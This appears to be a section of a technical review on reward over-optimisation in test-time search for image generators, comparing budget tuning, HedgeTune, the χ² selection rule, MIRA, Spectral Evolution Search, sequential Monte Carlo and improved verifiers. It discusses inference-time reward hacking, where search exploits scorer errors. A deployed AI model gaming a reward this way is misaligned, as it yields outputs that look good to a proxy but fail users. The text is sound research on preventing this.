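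Training results can't predict when a search will go wrong. The collapse at step 160 on FLUX can't be converted into a number of search candidates, and Leo Gao and colleagues found that even divergence from the original model is not a fair way to compare search with training. The number of candidates also limits how far best-of-N can optimise a score, and training has no such limit, so a small search should do less damage with the same scorer, and separate searches should keep more variety. Optimising a model's input noise by gradient falls between search and training because it leaves the weights unchanged but can find very unlikely images.

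Training results may understate the risk of search because most of them don't reveal the errors that come from scoring half-finished grids. Except for the method of Ziyi Zhang and colleagues, the training described here relies on scores for finished images or close estimates of them. On Janus, checking after every token pushed ImageReward below zero, while nine checks on completed candidates raised it at the same CLIPScore. Of the training studies above, only the one by Hong and colleagues uses an autoregressive generator, and it doesn't test scoring partway through an image.

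## What reduces over-optimisation during search?

A developer can reduce over-optimisation by making the search select less strictly, keeping its images close to what the generator normally produces, or improving the scorer. Only improving the scorer removes its mistakes. The other two make those mistakes harder for the search to reach, but usually give up some real improvement.

### Setting the budget with a held-out score

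The simplest remedy is to search less. A developer can run the search at several budgets on trial prompts, score the images with a measure the search didn't use, and pick a budget from the resulting curve.

The table compares three rules for choosing the number of checks, using the curve that Zhitong Gao and colleagues measured on FlexTok as an example. CLIPScore guided the beam search, and ImageReward was the held-out score. The average ImageReward has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so a budget that scores within 0.06 of the peak may be just as good.

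| Rule | Checks | Evaluations | CLIPScore (proxy) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | 256 | 14,080 | 111.5 | 0.43 |
| Highest held-out score | 64 | 4,480 | 98.3 | 0.60 |
| Smallest budget within 0.06 of the highest held-out score | 16 | 2,080 | 90.1 | 0.55 |

The last rule scores 0.05 points lower on ImageReward than the second, a difference that could be chance, and needs less than half as many evaluations. The aesthetic score, which wasn't used in the choice, is 4.52 with 16 checks and 4.49 with 64, so the longer search doesn't improve it either.

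A score used to set the budget is no longer fully held out, so the final test needs new prompts and another measure, preferably human ratings. Measuring the curve also takes a lot of computation, since the eight runs from 2 to 256 checks add up to 35,740 evaluations per caption. Best-of-N is easier to tune because one large batch of images per prompt gives the result for every smaller N. The best budget may also differ between generators. On Janus, ImageReward was highest with four checks, the smallest of the four budgets tried.

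Gao and colleagues suggest stopping a search early when the verifier's score levels off. This would save computation, but it wouldn't have prevented the decline on FlexTok, where CLIPScore was still climbing at 256 checks. A drop in a second scorer's score would be a better signal. Running ImageReward on the five kept images would take about 0.3 seconds per check, though its scores for very early images may be unreliable.

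Short lookahead makes each check more reliable without adding checks. On Janus with nine checks, generating eight more tokens before scoring raised ImageReward from 0.15 to 0.29 and needed 6,930 evaluations. Completing every candidate before scoring raised it to 0.38 but needed about 118,500. These scores are noisy, and a lookahead of 128 tokens reached only 0.26.

### Tuning N from a labelled sample

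For best-of-N, a developer can calculate the best budget. Let u be the share of the generator's images that score lower than a given image, and q(u) the average true quality of images at that rank. The expected quality of the selected image is

$$Q(N) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} q(u)\, du$$

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune in their paper on inference-time reward hacking. It uses labelled outputs to estimate how quality depends on the reward model's score, then finds the number of samples, N, at which quality stops rising.

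Suppose an image's quality equals its score percentile u for the lowest-scoring 95% of images and is zero for the top 5%, where the scorer is wrong. If the search keeps the highest-scoring of N images, the expected quality is Q(N) = 0.95^{N+1} · N/(N+1). This is 0.45 for a single image, peaks at 0.62 for N = 4, and falls to 0.32 for N = 20 and 0.01 for N = 100. In this example, choosing among more than four images lowers expected quality from its peak, even though the scorer is right about 95% of images.

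If people rate a random sample of images, few of their ratings will cover the high-scoring images that search tends to select. With N = 100, half of the selected images come from the top 0.7% of scores, and a random sample of 1,000 images contains about seven of those. The developer should therefore have people rate many more high-scoring images than a random sample would include, and correct for this oversampling when estimating q(u).

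HedgeTune can also tune a soft version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N candidates at random with weights that grow exponentially with the score. TTS-VAR resamples candidates in a similar way, and relaxing its selection slightly made no clear difference to GenEval scores.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Exponential weights still favour extreme scores heavily. At λ = 1, an image that scores 10 gets about 8,100 times the weight of one that scores 1. Huang and colleagues, whose analysis of best-of-N covers its loss from scorer errors, propose a more cautious rule based on the χ² divergence. Let w(x) be how many times as likely selection makes image x. The rule maximises

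$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\, s(x)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)^2]$$

where p is the generator's distribution, s the score and β the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$w(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(x) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

with the cutoff τ set so that w averages 1. Images below the cutoff are never selected, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. To apply the rule, the program draws N candidates, estimates τ from their scores, and accepts candidates at random with probabilities proportional to w. It needs no extra verifier calls.

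If scores have a maximum, w can't exceed 1 + (maximum − average)/β, however large N is. With scores between 0 and 1, an average of 0.5 and β = 0.1, selection can make an image at most six times as likely. If 1% of images have a glitch that earns the top score, at most 6% of the selected images will have it, whereas best-of-1,000 would return a glitched image almost every time.

In language-model experiments, this rule avoided the drop in accuracy that best-of-N shows at large N. A step-level search would weaken the guarantee, because the limits multiply across steps. A sixfold limit at each of nine checks allows some images to become about ten million times as likely.

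Of the evidence on these ways of limiting selection, only the budget curves come from step-level search in autoregressive image generators, and they include no human ratings. The tests of HedgeTune and the χ² rule used complete answers from language models.

### Penalising unusual images with MIRA

The second group of remedies was designed for diffusion models, where a method can raise the reward by changing the starting noise. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) follows the gradient of the reward to change the noise. It discourages improbable noise, but the images can still fail to match the prompt. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward and the prompt "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it.

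Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that the penalty should apply to the images, because noise vectors that are close together can produce very different ones. Their proof uses a simple chain of numbers in place of a diffusion model:

$$x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The chain starts at z and runs for T steps, and each ε is random noise with variance σ². The final value is normally distributed around θ^T z. For two starting points z₁ and z₂, the divergence between the final distributions is

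$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2 - 1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T} - 1)}\,(z_1 - z_2)^2$$

In a long chain with σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, this comes to 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and about 50 nats for θ = 100, so no single limit on the noise works for every network.

The result is weaker than the claim that closeness in noise doesn't imply closeness in images. For any fixed θ, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting points approach each other, so a tight enough limit would work in this example. The proof also covers only a linear chain, and a real diffusion network is far more complicated. Zhai and colleagues also show examples in which tiny changes to the noise visibly alter the image.

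MIRA minimises the following loss, averaged over possible denoising paths:

$$-r(x_0, c) + \beta \sum_t \sigma_t^2 \Big( \lVert s(x_t \mid z_0, c) \rVert^2 - \lVert s(x_t \mid z, c) \rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here r is the reward for the finished image x₀, z₀ is the original noise and z is the adjusted noise. The function s is the network's estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and σ_t² is the noise variance at step t. The derivation starts from a valid bound, since the divergence between two sets of images can't exceed the divergence between the denoising paths that produced them. The final formula only approximates this bound. It is a difference between two sums, so it can be negative, even though a true divergence is never negative.

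### Does MIRA beat a smaller search?

The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts, with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. CLIPScore is on a different scale from the one Gao and colleagues use.

| Method | Aesthetic (proxy) | CLIPScore | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.37 | – | 0.04 |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 5 |
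| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 5 |

MIRA has the highest CLIPScore, but it raises the aesthetic score by only 0.28, compared with 3.68 for DNO and 0.74 for best-of-50. Much of its resistance to over-optimisation may come from optimising less. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early also gives higher CLIPScores and lower rewards, but they don't compare MIRA with a DNO run stopped at the same reward, which would show whether the penalty does more than early stopping.

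In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's about 80% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the newer SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was 56%. People also preferred MIRA to ReNO, another noise-optimisation method, in 63% of comparisons on SDXL-Turbo. These studies show that MIRA does less damage than its closest competitors, but not that people prefer its images to unoptimised ones or to the result of best-of-50.

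GPT-4o made those comparisons. It preferred MIRA to no optimisation for 60% of the prompts, and to best-of-50 for 53% when both had the same running time. With 45 prompts, neither result is clearly different from an even split. GPT-4o's instructions were also to avoid vivid colours and extreme sharpening, which favours MIRA over DNO in particular.

### Searching only the coarse part of the noise

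*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) limits which parts of the starting noise the search can change. It uses a wavelet transform to separate the noise into broad patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies), and the search adjusts only the broad patterns. With the default four levels of separation, the search can change only one number in 256.

The search begins by drawing ten sets of broad patterns from the normal distribution that the generator expects. It completes and scores an image for each, keeps the five best found so far, and fits a new normal distribution to their broad patterns. It then draws the next ten sets from this distribution. A budget of 200 images allows 20 rounds.

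Ye and colleagues' theory predicts that a change at frequency ω affects the finished image in proportion to

$$\lVert \omega \rVert^{-b/2}$$

where b describes how quickly the strength of patterns falls with frequency in the generator's internal representation. They measured b at about 1.29 for SDXL. Doubling the frequency should therefore reduce the effect by about 36%. Fine patterns have less influence, but the formula alone doesn't make them negligible.

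With 200 images per prompt on SDXL, the method scored 6.55 on aesthetics, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200, and 1.62 on ImageReward, compared with 1.54. Limiting the search to broad patterns and searching non-randomly both seem necessary. In a separate test, the default method scored 6.49 on aesthetics, compared with 5.96 when it adjusted all frequencies and 6.28 when it searched the broad patterns at random.

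Ye and colleagues argue that the method resists over-optimisation because fine patterns that people can't see often fool reward models. They tested this by guiding the search with each of five scorers in turn (CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score) and scoring the resulting images with the other four. They report that the method generally beat the other search methods on these held-out scores too. This is useful evidence, but it includes no human ratings, and several of the five scorers build on CLIP and may share its errors.

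Freezing fine patterns also can't prevent mistakes in content. An attractive picture with a missing object or the wrong number of keys differs from a correct one in its broad structure, which this method searches more effectively than best-of-N does. The sampling distribution drifts from ordinary starting noise as the search proceeds, so the low-frequency restriction doesn't limit how unusual the images can become.

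### Correcting for unlikely steps

Sunwoo Kim, Minkyu Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, use sequential Monte Carlo, the general method behind Feynman-Kac steering. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the update to each partial image's weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{p(x_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{old}})}{q(x_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{old}})} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{v(x_{\text{new}}) - v(x_{\text{old}})}{\alpha}\right)$$

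where v is the predicted final reward, p the generator's probability for the step, and q the probability under the method that actually proposed it. A smaller α makes selection stricter. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the program resamples the group.

The ratio p/q lowers the weight of steps that the generator would rarely take. If a step raises the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and α = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 20. But if the proposal makes that step ten times as likely as the generator does, p/q is 0.1 and the weight only doubles.

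The target is still the generator's distribution tilted towards high rewards. If the scorer overrates pictures that the generator often makes, even a perfect sampler will produce more of them. The correction prevents the search from moving further from the generator's distribution than the chosen tilt allows, but it doesn't fix the scorer's errors.

Kim, Kim and Park report that the Monte Carlo method keeps images varied and raises their scores on reward models it didn't optimise. In Ye and colleagues' tests on SDXL, it matched best-of-200 on the aesthetic score (6.36 against 6.35) but reached a lower ImageReward (1.40 against 1.54). Zhai and colleagues compared it with MIRA at equal running time. GPT-4o chose MIRA's images for 38% of the prompts when the reward was aesthetic, 78% when it was darkness and 80% when it was brightness. The Monte Carlo method used 24 gigabytes of GPU memory and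 MIRA used 9.

### What would carry over to tokens?

Sequential Monte Carlo transfers most directly to autoregressive image generation, because the generator already gives an exact probability for every token, which the program can use to calculate p/q. This ratio is 1 when the search draws tokens from the unchanged generator, and it corrects for the difference when the search uses a modified distribution, such as one with stronger prompt guidance. Estimating v is still hard, because a half-finished grid is a poor predictor of the final reward.

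MIRA's gradient steps don't transfer to discrete tokens, but its aim does. Gao and colleagues point out that a search can maximise

$$g(x, c) + \lambda \log p(x \mid c)$$

instead of the verifier's score g alone. Suppose one image scores 0.95 with a log-probability of −1,400, and another scores 0.90 with −1,380. At λ = 0.005, the totals are −6.05 and −6.00, so the search picks the second image even though its score is lower. A large λ would favour plain images, because repetitive content is easy to predict. Gao and colleagues tested log-probability alone and as one vote in their ensemble, but they don't report a test of this sum.

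A natural counterpart to Spectral Evolution Search would search only over Infinity's coarse scales or FlexTok's early tokens, then let the generator finish alone. This would stop the verifier from selecting fine details that raise its score without improving the image. However, verifiers are least reliable on early images. On FlexTok, adding checks on the first few tokens coincided with a lower ImageReward. Lookahead would make the early scores more reliable but take much more computation.

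None of these three methods has results from step-level search in an autoregressive generator, so their value there remains a prediction.

### Checking images with an object detector

A rule-based verifier replaces a learned overall judgement with specific checks. The Grounded SAM verifier in Gao and colleagues' ensemble locates objects with Grounding DINO, outlines them with SAM and classifies their colours with CLIP. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

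Capping the score at 1 limits how far the search can optimise against the detector, but an image can still score 1 because of a detector error. The checks don't measure beauty or realism, so a developer could require images to pass them and use a preference model to choose among those that do.

In the GenEval comparison on FlexTok, this verifier helped most on position and on matching colours to objects. But accuracy on counting was no better than without search, and accuracy on two objects fell from 56% to 51%, even though the verifier checks for both.

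A search guided by GenEval's own metric reached 81% on counting and 83% on two objects. The generator could therefore produce many more correct images than the Grounded SAM verifier found. The two scorers use similar rules, so the gap probably comes from detection errors, perhaps especially on partial images. Such errors make a verifier less reliable even when its rules are explicit.

Overall, ImageReward achieves about half the gain that GenEval's metric does, so a better scorer could still improve results a lot. On position, even GenEval's metric reaches only 41%, so further progress there also needs a better generator or a larger search.

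Gao and colleagues modelled their checks on GenEval's pipeline, so GenEval isn't an independent test of the detector. They also gave the verifier the benchmark's lists of objects, colours and relations. For ordinary prompts, a language model would have to extract these, which would add another source of error. The verifier takes 181 milliseconds per image, or 82 seconds for the 450 calls in the default search. The study has no human ratings, but it directly tests step-level search in an autoregressive generator.

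### Teaching a reward model to check the prompt

Su and colleagues argue that ordinary preference pairs let a model rely on style, so they add pairs in which the same image appears with two prompts, one correct and one wrong.

To see why this helps, split the reward into a part a(x) that depends only on the image and a part m(x, c) that depends on how well it matches the prompt. For an ordinary pair, training acts on the difference

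$$a(x_w) - a(x_l) + m(x_w, c) - m(x_l, c)$$

When both prompts share an image, a(x) cancels:

$$m(x, c_w) - m(x, c_l)$$

Making the image more attractive can't help the model answer correctly, so it has to learn the match.

Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets of images with questions or captions. To create the wrong prompts, they swapped the attributes of two objects, reversed relations such as left and right, or changed a count by one. They trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on these pairs and about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. The model predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and kept much more of its visual understanding.

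Other ways of protecting the model's visual understanding worked less well. Updating fewer weights helped only a little and made preference predictions worse. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models also failed, and the averaged models scored lower on visual understanding than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict. Adjusting the model's probability of answering "yes", instead of adding a separate output for the score, preserved most of its understanding but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

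In best-of-50 selection with SD-Turbo, the new scorer reached 64.5% on GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next-best scorer. With FLUX.1-schnell, it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7%. Both generators are one-step models related to diffusion, so the test doesn't show how the scorer performs on partial images, and it didn't include human ratings of the selected images. However, the gain is unlikely to come from exploiting the scorer, because GenEval is fairly independent of the training data and the new scorer led at every N tested.

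### Reasoning before scoring

Some vision-language scorers write out an analysis before giving a score. This could help with counting or position, because the model can list the objects before judging the whole image. Su and colleagues compared their own model, which outputs only a number, with VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which produces judgements in words. Their model gave higher GenEval scores than both, so good training data can matter more than written reasoning.

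Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, studied how to get a more accurate score from a model that analyses before it scores. They ask the model for a rating on a 20-level scale and average all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 14 a probability of 0.5, 15 a probability of 0.3 and 16 a probability of 0.2, the score is 14.7. Taking only the most probable level would give 14, and would give the same score to another candidate whose most probable level is 14 but whose remaining probability lies on lower levels.

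On pairs of attempts at computer tasks, the finer scale raised the verifier's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In separate tests, repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion. These tests concern coding agents, not images, and measure accuracy on existing attempts without increasing the search budget.

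Repeating evaluations doesn't remove any bias in the verifier, and it is slow. At 500 milliseconds per answer, 16 evaluations at each of 450 verifier calls would take an hour per prompt, and written analysis would take even longer. A more practical design would use a fast scorer during generation and the slow one only for the last few images.

### Retraining on images that fooled the scorer

A developer can also have people label images that scored highly during search, then retrain the scorer on those labels. This targets the mistakes that matter during search, which may be almost absent from ordinary training data. In the earlier example of a 1% glitch, about one in 100 random images has the glitch, compared with about 63 in 100 winners of best-of-100 searches.

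The new labels should include both good and bad images with high scores. Otherwise, the scorer may learn to penalise every feature that the failures share, such as warm light. Pairs with the same image but different prompts could also help. If a search for "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat" returns a beautiful hat with no ring, the developer can label "a fluffy hat" as the correct prompt for that image and the original request as the wrong one.

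One round of retraining is unlikely to be enough, because the next search will find different mistakes in the retrained scorer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) updated the preference models used to train their language models about once a week with fresh human comparisons. ArtifactReward also uses labelled failures, but Hong and colleagues tested it only as a training reward, so its effect on step-level search is unknown. A direct test would be to retrain a scorer on search winners, repeat the same search with new prompts, and have people compare the images at each search budget.
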